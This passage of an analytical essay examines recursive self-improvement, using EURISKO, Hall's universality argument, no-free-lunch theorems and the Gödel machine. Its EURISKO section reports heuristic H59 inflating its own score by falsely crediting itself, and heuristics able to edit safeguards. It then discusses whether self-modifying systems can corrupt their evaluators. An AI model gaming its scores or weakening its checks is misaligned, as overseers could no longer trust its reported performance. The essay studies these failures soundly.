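AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculates the score as if the aircraft had made its whole flight on one battery charge. Its 24 kg of batteries store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules in total. Dividing the 56,000 km it flew by that energy gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule, and multiplying by its mass of 75 kg gives 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule. But the Zephyr runs entirely on solar power and recharges its batteries so that it can fly at night, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*.

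AI Impacts says the flight lasted 26 days, but a footnote on the same page gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days. The 26-day figure is from an earlier flight, which The Engineer covered in *Airbus's new Zephyr aircraft makes 26-day record maiden flight*. If the Zephyr used one full battery charge for each of the 62 days, its score falls to about 1.8, well inside the albatross's range. This correction is rough because the aircraft may not have drained its battery every night, and because it leaves out the sunlight that drove the propellers directly by day. Counting that sunlight would lower the score further.

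The original method mostly measures how long the Zephyr stayed in the air. An albatross has to eat more to fly further, but the Zephyr's battery stays the same size however long it flies. UST Media reports that the target for future flights is 4,800 hours. At the same average speed, a flight that long would more than triple the Zephyr's score without any improvement to the aircraft. One can defend the method, because AI Impacts didn't count the energy the albatross takes from the wind either. But the reversal is still poor evidence that engineers have overtaken evolution on efficiency, and it seems more accurate to call the two roughly equal.

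A draw between aircraft and albatrosses would be a problem for the argument that it would be a coincidence if machines stopped at the natural level. A seabird that wastes energy on long journeys may starve, so natural selection strongly favored efficient albatrosses and may have brought them close to what physics allows. Engineers would then run into the same limit, and the match would not be a coincidence. AI Impacts suggested something similar in 2020, when it took the narrow spread of the scores as some evidence that much higher performance would be hard to reach. The revised page omits that remark.

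The argument from coincidence therefore works only for abilities that evolution hasn't pushed close to a physical limit. Intelligence may well be one of them, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little power, and a data centre doesn't. But the evidence for this comes from facts about brains, and the comparison with aircraft adds little to it.

Beating nature doesn't remove every limit, either. Airliners settled at around 575 mph because that speed uses fuel more efficiently, and the faster Concorde was retired partly because it cost so much to maintain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic. He agrees that aeroplanes improved enormously, but compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which takes a rocket rather than a better aeroplane. He expects that human-level AI will likewise need different principles from today's systems. We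 can't tell from the analogy whether he is right, because engineers knew how far away the Moon was, and we have no such measurement for human-level intelligence.

### No aircraft designed its successor

Flight is a case of weak self-improvement. Human engineers changed the wings and engines and used wind tunnels and test flights to find out which changes worked. People supplied all the ideas and money, though aircraft sales did help pay for more research. But neither the Wright Flyer nor a 747 can design aircraft, and flying in one doesn't make an engineer more intelligent.

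We therefore can't use the history of flight to determine whether the return factor for AI research is above 1. Efficiency rose by a little over 3% a year from the Flyer to the 747. People made both the efficiency and speed improvements, so we can't forecast slow progress for a seed AI from that figure or fast progress from the rise in speed.

Few writers apply the comparison specifically to self-improving AI. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* uses flight to compare evolution with intelligence, and a commenter objected that the example was "wildly biased" against humans. Even if human engineers had outperformed evolution on every measure, that would show only that intelligent designers can do better than natural selection. A critic of seed AI can accept this and still doubt that each improvement would make the next one easier to find.

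Yudkowsky rejected this kind of argument from analogy in 1998. When someone on a mailing list asked where his estimates of very fast growth came from, if not from analogy, he answered that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences and that "this is not a time for analogic reasoning". He based the estimates on his own design, and expected a seed AI to advance in sudden jumps with bottlenecks between them. He was right to reject the analogy, but nobody ever got his design to work, so it couldn't provide evidence for very fast growth either.

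## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

EURISKO, the program that Yudkowsky admired, ran in the early 1980s and changed some of the rules that guided its own search for ideas. Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed it from AM, his 1970s program for discovering mathematics. Neither program came close to general intelligence. But EURISKO did on a small scale what Yudkowsky only planned, and Lenat wrote about its failures as well as its successes.

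### How AM searched for mathematics

AM started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets. It also had 243 heuristics (rules of thumb) for finding new concepts and judging whether they were interesting. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reported that within an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of well-known concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. AM conjectured the theorems from examples and did not prove any of them.

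One heuristic was to take an interesting function, choose an extreme kind of result, and find the inputs that produce it. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, describes how AM applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors. Having exactly two divisors is an extreme result, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM also tried three divisors, found 4, 9, 25 and 49, and conjectured that all such numbers are perfect squares.

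AM kept its possible next steps on a list called the agenda. A heuristic might add the task of finding examples of a new concept, and the results would trigger other heuristics that added more tasks. The heuristics never changed. They suited AM's new concepts less and less as it moved further from set theory, and Lenat concluded that AM needed a way to find new heuristics.

### Rules that worked on other rules

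EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes this form as a box with slots, giving the example of an energy gun from a war game. One slot listed the categories the gun belonged to, such as offensive weapon. Another, called Worth, held a score between 0 and 1000. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that the gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to it.

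Each heuristic also had a Worth, and slots for its conditions and actions. A heuristic for improving concepts could therefore work on other heuristics or on itself.

The program chose a topic, took the highest-rated task from that topic's agenda, and checked whether the reasons for doing it still held. Then it ran the heuristics that seemed relevant and recorded how long they took and what they produced. It used these records to calculate later scores.

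Lenat follows one heuristic, R26, through a full cycle. R26 compares two slots of a concept that hold the same type of content. If the first slot is usually less interesting than the second, but is more interesting in this concept, R26 recommends a variant with the first slot's content in the second. For example, a mathematical concept has slots for examples and non-examples. When the non-examples are more interesting, R26 makes a new concept with them as its examples. This is one way to get from composite numbers to primes.

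EURISKO then applied R26 to R26. The heuristic had one slot for conditions about computer time and another for a quick test of relevance. Computer time matters little for most heuristics, but R26 could trigger so much work that it ran very slowly. EURISKO therefore created R26′, whose relevance test also required plenty of spare time. R26′ proved more useful, so its Worth rose while the original's fell, and EURISKO eventually archived R26.

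This was recursive self-improvement, because R26′ went on to work on other heuristics. The gain was small, since the new version did much the same thing as the old one but wasted less time. Lenat gives no figure for how much the whole program improved.

Other changes made things worse. EURISKO once generalised a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing an "and" with "or" in its initial relevance test. The new version passed that test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions. At first it followed these rules only some of the time and tracked their results. It kept two, one in altered form.

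### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became known for winning a war game. In Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships. A ship had about 50 design parameters with around ten values each, so there were some 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs for a single ship. Lenat encoded the game by hand as 146 new concepts. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

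Lenat started EURISKO with twenty large ships, each carrying one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that about twenty giant ships would be best, and most players brought something similar to the 1981 tournament. EURISKO ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons.

This fleet won because it outnumbered its opponents. Each large enemy ship could sink about one ship in an exchange of fire, so twenty of them needed several exchanges to destroy 96. In a typical battle, the first exchange left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After the fourth, EURISKO had 46 ships and the enemy had one.

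The fleet also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. EURISKO had found the design by accident, in a battle where one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the other side kept missing. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the fleet began to lose, it could leave this ship in front, repair the others behind it, and effectively restart the battle. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

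The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour. One of its design rules from 1981, to choose nearly extreme solutions, still worked, which is good evidence that EURISKO had learned something it could reuse. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, the organisers then threatened to cancel the tournament if Lenat entered again, and he agreed not to.

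Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. After about every twelve hours of computing, he looked through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded ones he liked, which comes to roughly a hundred inspections over the 1,300 hours he reports. The 60/40 split is his own judgement, and he reports no run without his corrections that would let us test it. He also says the second-place fleet in 1981 was similar, though less extreme, so at least one other entrant had found much of the same idea without EURISKO.

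### Why progress slowed

EURISKO's other main success was in designing three-dimensional microchips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports some novel designs and design rules. Lenat thought chips and war games suited the program because people had explored them so little.

EURISKO did less well in elementary mathematics, where it started with 50 heuristics and considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, and 11 of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. To estimate the return factor, we would need to know whether a second run with the 11 additions would have found more than the first, but Lenat doesn't report one.

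EURISKO could also edit parts of its own code. Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, has a fast test for whether two items are the same object and a slower one for whether their contents match. EURISKO found that the fast test could often replace the slow one, and made this change in its own code. The changes occasionally improved the program, but most introduced bugs. Lenat also let EURISKO edit its main control loop to improve it, but this always caused bugs.

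In 1984, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* examined why AM had done so well and why its methods were so hard to apply to heuristics. It concluded that AM had been lucky in its programming language, Lisp, an explanation Lenat had already published in outline. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of Lisp and found new concepts by altering the code. One procedure tested whether two sets were equal. It took an item from the first set, checked that the second set contained it, removed it from both, and repeated these steps until the sets were empty. AM dropped the check and just removed one item from each set. The altered procedure tested whether two sets have the same number of members, which led AM to the concept of number.

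Small changes to AM's Lisp definitions often gave meaningful results because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics. This stopped working as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. It failed for heuristics from the start, because many of them took more than a page of Lisp and almost any change made them useless.

To remedy this, Lenat split heuristics into many small slots with narrow purposes, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. But the splitting took years, and people did much of the work. EURISKO later helped by defining new kinds of slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

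EURISKO still needed people to enter the basic concepts of each new field. According to LessWrong, this is why Lenat next started Cyc, a project to supply general knowledge through a huge collection of common-sense facts, most of them entered by hand. EURISKO clearly couldn't keep improving without its programmer, though this doesn't establish that every program of this kind must eventually stall.

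### Doubts about the claims, and the recovered code

Other researchers found it hard to tell how much AM had done. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI, which was that researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always making their theoretical content clear. This lack of clarity is a serious problem for a claim about machine discovery, because we can't judge what a program added without knowing how much its author built in.

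Lenat's partial answer was that he wrote down nearly all of AM's heuristics before he wrote any code, and that he thought it unfair to include one that could help in only a single situation. But he admitted that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because he had given the program the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

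Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had gone on to study why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared. He credited Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems, and considered this unusual in a field that tended to move on after a few good examples.

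EURISKO was even harder to check, because Lenat kept the code private and later said he had no copy. In late 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame found the source code of both AM and EURISKO in an archive of old Stanford files. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files while Lenat was alive, and that another programmer had since run EURISKO "with almost no changes". That programmer, seveno4, gives instructions in *EURISKO* for running the program in Medley Interlisp, a surviving version of the Lisp system Lenat used.

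The recovered program runs, but White_Flame doesn't report repeating the tournament work or the cycle with R26. Even a new run might not settle how much EURISKO achieved. Lenat did the fleet designs on Xerox machines, and the recovered files come from his Stanford account, so the versions may differ. A new run would also lack his decisions each morning about which heuristics to remove or reward.

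### Rules that raised their own scores

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 could do this without understanding scores. EURISKO tried many changes to its heuristics and favoured the ones with high scores. The scores depended partly on a record of which heuristics had made each discovery, and the heuristics could edit that record. So a heuristic that falsified the record could score as well as one that made real discoveries.

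EURISKO's fleets also exploited flaws in the game's rules. In the 1981 game, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit did no harm. Lenat acknowledged that this was useless for real naval design, but it was an advantage in a tournament with the same rule. H59's false credit, by contrast, only helped its own score. Because no heuristic could edit the tournament, its results are better evidence than any score inside the program.

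Lenat had trouble preventing this kind of cheating because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. This meant that EURISKO couldn't improve that part either, so progress in judging heuristics still depended on Lenat.

In another case, during what Lenat called an ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Luckily, this heuristic was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

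The designers of a seed AI, or of a modern agent that rewrites its own code, also have to decide whether the system can change its evaluator. If it can, a modification that corrupts the scores may look like the best one yet. If it can't, people have to supply an evaluator that still works once the system is far more capable than they are. A more intelligent program might recognise a trick like H59's, as Lenat did by watching EURISKO run, but it might also invent tricks that are much harder to spot.

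## Hall's analysis of whether a learner can improve without limit

EURISKO ran short of useful changes, and other learning programs had stalled before it. Many AI researchers came to think that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) accepted that many programs had a limit, but asked whether every possible program must have one.

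Hall took his central idea from the theory of computation. A pocket calculator can do only the operations built into it, but a machine with a few more basic abilities can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Hall asked whether learning has a similar level, at which a program can improve itself without limit, and called this hypothetical ability "universality".

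Universality is a stronger property than being past the takeoff threshold, since a system could keep improving without its programmers for years and still stop eventually. It also doesn't follow from human-level ability. If people can build an AI equal to themselves, that AI can presumably build another, but perhaps neither can build anything better. Hall also treated processing speed as a separate question. A faster machine with a ceiling would only reach it sooner. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would work 1,000 times as fast as a person and read a book in a second. (This assumes computing power doubles every year. At 18 months per doubling, the factor is about 100.)

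### Hall's case against unlimited improvement

Many animals learn, but Hall points out that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try. Humans learn much of what they know in fixed phases, such as the one for language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No person has shown runaway self-improvement. This is good evidence about individual brains, but it is weaker evidence about programs that can change their own code, because people can't add neurons or edit the ones they have.

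The record of AI research was also discouraging. Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave the field its name. According to Hall, in the half century that followed, programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area their designers had defined in advance, and the more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in.

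Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrates how self-improvement can stall. A program that makes other programs faster can also optimise its own code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, for a combined gain of about 24%, and find nothing left to improve after a few more rounds. The numbers are only illustrative, but the reason for stopping is general. The faster version has the same optimisation techniques as the original and has already applied them all to its own code.

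Hall's last argument against universality concerns inductive bias, a learner's assumptions about which patterns to expect. Every learner needs some, because any finite set of data fits many patterns. The numbers 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gap grows by two each time. A learner with strong assumptions can learn quickly from a few examples, but it will miss patterns that its assumptions exclude. One with weak assumptions might find those patterns, but only with more data or time than anyone can supply. So every practical learner seems to have limited generality.

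### Evolution, science and Hall's conclusion

Hall's case against a limit starts with natural systems that have done what engineers could not. Living cells constantly copy themselves, which no factory can do. Evolution also seems to have avoided the problem that stopped AM, EURISKO's predecessor. As AM built more concepts, the possible combinations multiplied and useful ones became harder to find. By the same reasoning, Hall argues, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to adapt it. This is a reasonable argument against a universal ceiling, though evolution was far too slow to suggest that the search can be fast.

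Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of a universal learner. A scientist has a limited memory, grows old and often becomes attached to one way of seeing a problem. But other scientists make different assumptions, and eventually somebody's assumptions fit, so the community can replace a bad inductive bias even when most of its members can't. Hall sees no upper limit to what science can learn, and concludes that universality is possible and that science is at least one example.

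The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A few centuries of progress can show that science hasn't reached a limit yet, but not that it never will. Science is also mostly a case of weak self-improvement, so it isn't evidence of what happens when the improver itself gets better.

Hall concluded from his analysis that self-improvement without limit would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than others had imagined. He also estimated that a single AI of human ability would need one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. The prediction about programming now looks wrong. The hardware estimate also matters less than it seemed to, because a company that has trained a model can usually run many copies of it.

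But many copies of one AI may not make a community in Hall's sense, because they share the same blind spots. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave 55 software problems to 30 coding agents from one model family. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the problems, including some that none of them solved. The agents worked separately rather than building on each other's results as scientists do, so this isn't a full test of Hall's idea. It does suggest that the members of a population of AIs would need real differences to find assumptions that one AI would miss.

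### What Solomonoff induction can learn

Hall's most mathematical argument for universality uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the rest. If two programs fit the data and one is 15 bits shorter, the shorter one has 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, times the weight.

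Suppose a program of *n* bits generates the sequence. The total starting weight of all programs is at most 1, and the true program always keeps its 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Whenever the method gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, at least half of the surviving weight disappears. This can happen at most *n* times, because after that only the true program's weight would remain. So the method can learn any regularity that a program can produce, and the limit on its serious mistakes depends only on the program's length.

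No computer can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without producing the next symbol and there is no general way to identify them in advance. Hall adds that a computable version of the method could not be complete. If a computer could make the predictions, we could write a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor would always be wrong about this sequence, even though a fairly short program generates it. Every learner we can build therefore has some patterns it will never learn.

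Hall is encouraged that computable methods can approximate the ideal more and more closely. He argues that this rules out any theorem that all learners must stop at one fixed level. That seems right, but it doesn't prevent a particular learner from getting stuck, or show that a learner can find the next approximation by itself. The computation required may also be enormous. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, so a method that tries them all needs twice as many trials for each bit it adds. Such a method could improve forever and still make almost no progress in a human lifetime.

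### No free lunch

The best-known theorems on the other side are the "no free lunch" theorems. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, they show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible tasks. For example, if every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, then half of the sequences that match what a learner has seen so far continue with heads and half with tails, so any method of guessing the next flip is right half the time.

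In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network software Keras, used this result in an essay against the intelligence explosion. He concluded that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we can understand an intelligent system only in relation to a specific problem. On this view, an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, and an AI could likewise become very good at certain tasks but not at problem-solving in general.

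The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed that anyone would use a trivial fact about random problems to draw conclusions about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He accepted the theorem but pointed out that the real world is nothing like an average over all possible sequences. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times is much more likely to land heads again than tails, but under the theorem's assumption the chance is still one half.

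Yudkowsky compares several ways to predict coin flips. Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating an unknown frequency, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. The table shows what each method predicts for two sequences.

| Method | Probability of heads after HTTHTTHTTHTT | Probability of heads after 1,000 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all sequences as equally likely | 50% | 50% |
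| Always predict 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 36% | 99.9% |
| A person looking for patterns | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

Laplace's rule works for a coin with any bias, while the fixed prediction works for only one bias. A person can also recognise repeating patterns, and Solomonoff induction could find any pattern that a reasonably short program generates. If the coin is fair, the more general methods lose very little by looking for a bias or pattern that isn't there. Some learners are therefore more general than others in a useful sense, even though the theorem is true.

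This is a convincing reply to Chollet's use of the theorem. The theorem does support the more modest claim that a learner can't succeed without assumptions that suit its environment, and Hall had made much the same point about inductive bias. But the theorem doesn't show how well human assumptions suit our world, or how much better a machine's could be. Yudkowsky's answer removes an objection to an intelligence explosion without giving a positive reason to expect one, and he says he didn't intend it as a full case.

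### What a closed program can gain

A further limit applies to a program that improves itself without any outside information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that produces the file and then stops. Suppose that a program *p*<sub>0</sub> rewrites itself repeatedly, with no new data and no random choices, and call the version after *n* rewrites *p*<sub>*n*</sub>. Anyone could reproduce this version from the original program, the number *n*, and a short instruction to run the process until then. Therefore

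*K*(*p*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ *K*(*p*<sub>0</sub>) + *K*(*n*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. The number *n* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to write down, plus a little to mark where it ends. A thousand rewrites can thus add about 10 bits of algorithmic information, and a billion can add about 30.

Algorithmic information takes no account of computing time, so it doesn't show that such a program can't become much more intelligent. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, but finding it is difficult. A program that rewrote itself to find good moves a thousand times faster would be far more useful, though it might contain almost no new algorithmic information.

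Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss the same puzzle using the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human games. Its rules and training method are short, yet training produced a large network that plays better than any person. They propose a different measure, "epiplexity", of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Another of their examples is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. A learner with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by simulating every cell. A more limited learner does better by noticing that certain shapes persist and move, although nobody wrote those shapes into the rules.

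Computation can therefore produce knowledge that is new to the learner. Finzi and colleagues caution that more epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), a system that trains on its own output must also keep producing data that is neither too simple nor too hard for the current model, which would learn little from either.

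The limit still matters for facts that don't follow from what a program already knows, such as the results of some chemical experiments, which it can't learn by rewriting itself. A closed system might become superhuman at mathematics or programming while lacking knowledge of much of the physical world. Programming skill might be enough for a seed AI at first.

### When self-modification outruns the data

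*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines what happens when a system changes how it learns. It uses a standard called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner meets this standard if, with enough examples, it will very probably come close to the best rule in its family of possible rules. "Distribution-free" means that this must hold whatever source the examples come from.

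The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the family, which Wang and colleagues measure by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule sorts points on a line into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. If the polynomials have degree at most *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. Polynomials of degree up to 9 can therefore fit any labels on ten points, including random ones, so a perfect fit to ten examples would be no evidence of how the rule will do on an eleventh.

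If the system can raise the degree whenever doing so improves its score, each change may look sensible, but the family can grow faster than the data. Wang and colleagues prove that the PAC guarantee still holds if and only if the union of all the families the system could reach has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately isn't enough, because that of their union may still be infinite.

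The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from one fixed source, that errors have a bounded cost, and that the system changes one kind of component at a time. It counts examples but not computing time. An agent that gathers its own data in a changing world violates the first assumption. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such worst-case theory would predict. To prove that a system will push itself past the limit, they assume that its goal directly rewards extra capacity, a goal few designers would want.

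They also propose a safeguard with two tests. A change must improve results on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new family must stay within a fixed limit on capacity. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least some amount *τ*, which limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best rule within the limit has an error of 10%, and *τ* is two percentage points, the limit is ten changes. More data would allow a higher limit on capacity and perhaps further progress.

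The safeguard works only if the system can't weaken it. Lenat had the same problem with EURISKO, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved it.

### Fixed and growing sets of possible changes

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues study the simpler question of whether the gains from repeated revision must shrink. Suppose every round of revision raises a quality score that can't exceed 1. A system that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4 in total, so the gains must eventually approach zero. If every round instead adds at least some fixed amount, the score will pass any ceiling. They call this a "stationarity dichotomy". An agent levels off if its set of reachable changes is fixed, and it can avoid this only if that set keeps growing.

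Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply this analysis to a coding agent that rewrites its scaffold while its model stays frozen. They assume that a new scaffold can make more changes reachable, for example when the agent writes a testing tool that lets it check patches it couldn't check before. They also assume that the frozen model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. The agent must therefore level off eventually, though it may improve a great deal first. Both assumptions are plausible, but the conclusion depends mostly on them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would test whether scaffold changes expand what an agent can reach, but they have not run it.

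Their data can't settle the matter. The amount of code changed fell from one revision to the next in 401 real software development sessions, but it also fell in sessions from before programmers had AI tools.

The dichotomy also leaves out an important case, in which the gains shrink towards zero but their sum has no limit. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave this way, though their sum takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10. A self-improving system could likewise keep improving without a ceiling or an explosion. It could also have a ceiling so far above human ability that reaching it would change the world. So evidence that each round helps less than the last doesn't by itself show how far the system will go.

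### The introspection threshold

Von Neumann argued that machines below a certain complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself.

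A program can simulate, evaluate and modify itself without a logical contradiction. Kleene's recursion theorem says that for any procedure that always turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the version the procedure makes from it. Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified program. The theorem then implies that some program does all this to itself.

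They prove that such a program can eventually reach every possible source code. This is less impressive than it sounds because the proof has the program work through possible texts in order while an evaluator accepts every one. Even short programs have an astronomical number of possible texts, and most would be useless.

They also prove that the program needs an internal description of itself. The two main assumptions are that it receives none of its own code from outside and that it works out its own changes rather than undergoing random ones. The program must also be able to change any part of itself in any way and keep this ability afterwards. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models meet these conditions, since a model has only partial information about its own workings and can't inspect all its weights.

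The first assumption limits what we can conclude about actual AI development. A company can give an AI its training code and let it help build a successor. Zhang and colleagues would count this as dependence on outside help, but it could still produce rapid progress. Their threshold therefore seems to describe a strict form of independence more than a level of ability needed for a fast takeoff. They also say crossing it wouldn't guarantee better performance.

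Another of their theorems uses Rice's theorem to show that no evaluator can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. But an evaluator can still test a particular program for a limited time, or accept only programs with a proof of improvement. The Gödel machine, a design for a self-modifying program, takes the second approach. An AI can therefore make many real improvements without being able to recognise every possible improvement.

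### Why the theorems give no rate

These results are compatible both with a seed AI that stalls after a 24% gain and with one that becomes a thousand times more capable in a year. Solomonoff's guarantee limits the number of mistakes, Wang and colleagues count examples and accepted changes, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues count rounds of revision. None of them relates these numbers to months of AI research. To forecast a takeoff, we would also need the return factor and the length of each round, which depend on the particular system.

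## The Gödel machine and theorems about agents that change themselves

EURISKO kept the changes that scored well, and one of its heuristics came to falsify the scores. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003), a computer scientist at a Swiss research institute, proposed a much stricter test, under which a program changes its own code only after proving mathematically that the change is worth making. This design is still the most exact description of a seed AI. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

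### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself.

1. The programmers store a set of axioms in the machine. These describe its hardware, its initial code, the costs of its actions, whatever they know about its environment, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability.
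2. They also store a utility function, a formula for the machine's goal. Typically this is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that they are useful.
4. For each rewrite, it compares two options at a stated time *t*. The machine can run the rewrite, or it can leave its code alone and keep searching.
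5. If the searcher proves that the first option has the higher expected utility, the machine runs the rewrite at time *t*. The new code may replace anything in the old software, including the proof searcher.

The initial code can contain a complete description of itself, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. The machine can also read parts of its own memory and use what it finds as theorems. This helps because the fastest way to find out what a program will output is sometimes to run it. The searcher builds its proofs with a small set of instructions that allow only axioms, valid inferences and observations of memory, so the proofs can't contain a false step.

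Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO's code from the rest of the program, but Schmidhuber protects none of the Gödel machine's software, because the machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, even one that damages the proof searcher. Such damage is occasionally useful. If the machine's whole task is to press a lever forever, for example, it may delete the searcher to save time. It can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is an improvement by the present one. A new function that simply assigned huge rewards would fail this test.

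### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", by which he means that running the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The utility of waiting takes into account all the rewrites the searcher might find later, so the machine won't take a small improvement now if it would do better to wait for a large one.

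The theorem follows almost directly from the rule for accepting rewrites. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the result seems to hold only if they are also true. If the programmers wrote a consistent but mistaken description of the environment, the machine could validly prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a machine runs for 10,000 seconds and earns one point for each task it completes. Each task takes 10 seconds, and the proof search takes half the machine's time, so it earns one point every 20 seconds. A rewrite would take 100 seconds to install, cut each task to five seconds and end the search. The table shows what happens if the machine finds the proof early or late, assuming no better rewrite would turn up afterwards.

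| Proof found after | Points already earned | Further points with the rewrite | Further points without it | Total with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 seconds | 100 | 1,580 | 400 | 1,680 |
| 5,000 seconds | 250 | 980 | 250 | 1,230 |
| 8,000 seconds | 400 | 380 | 100 | 780 |

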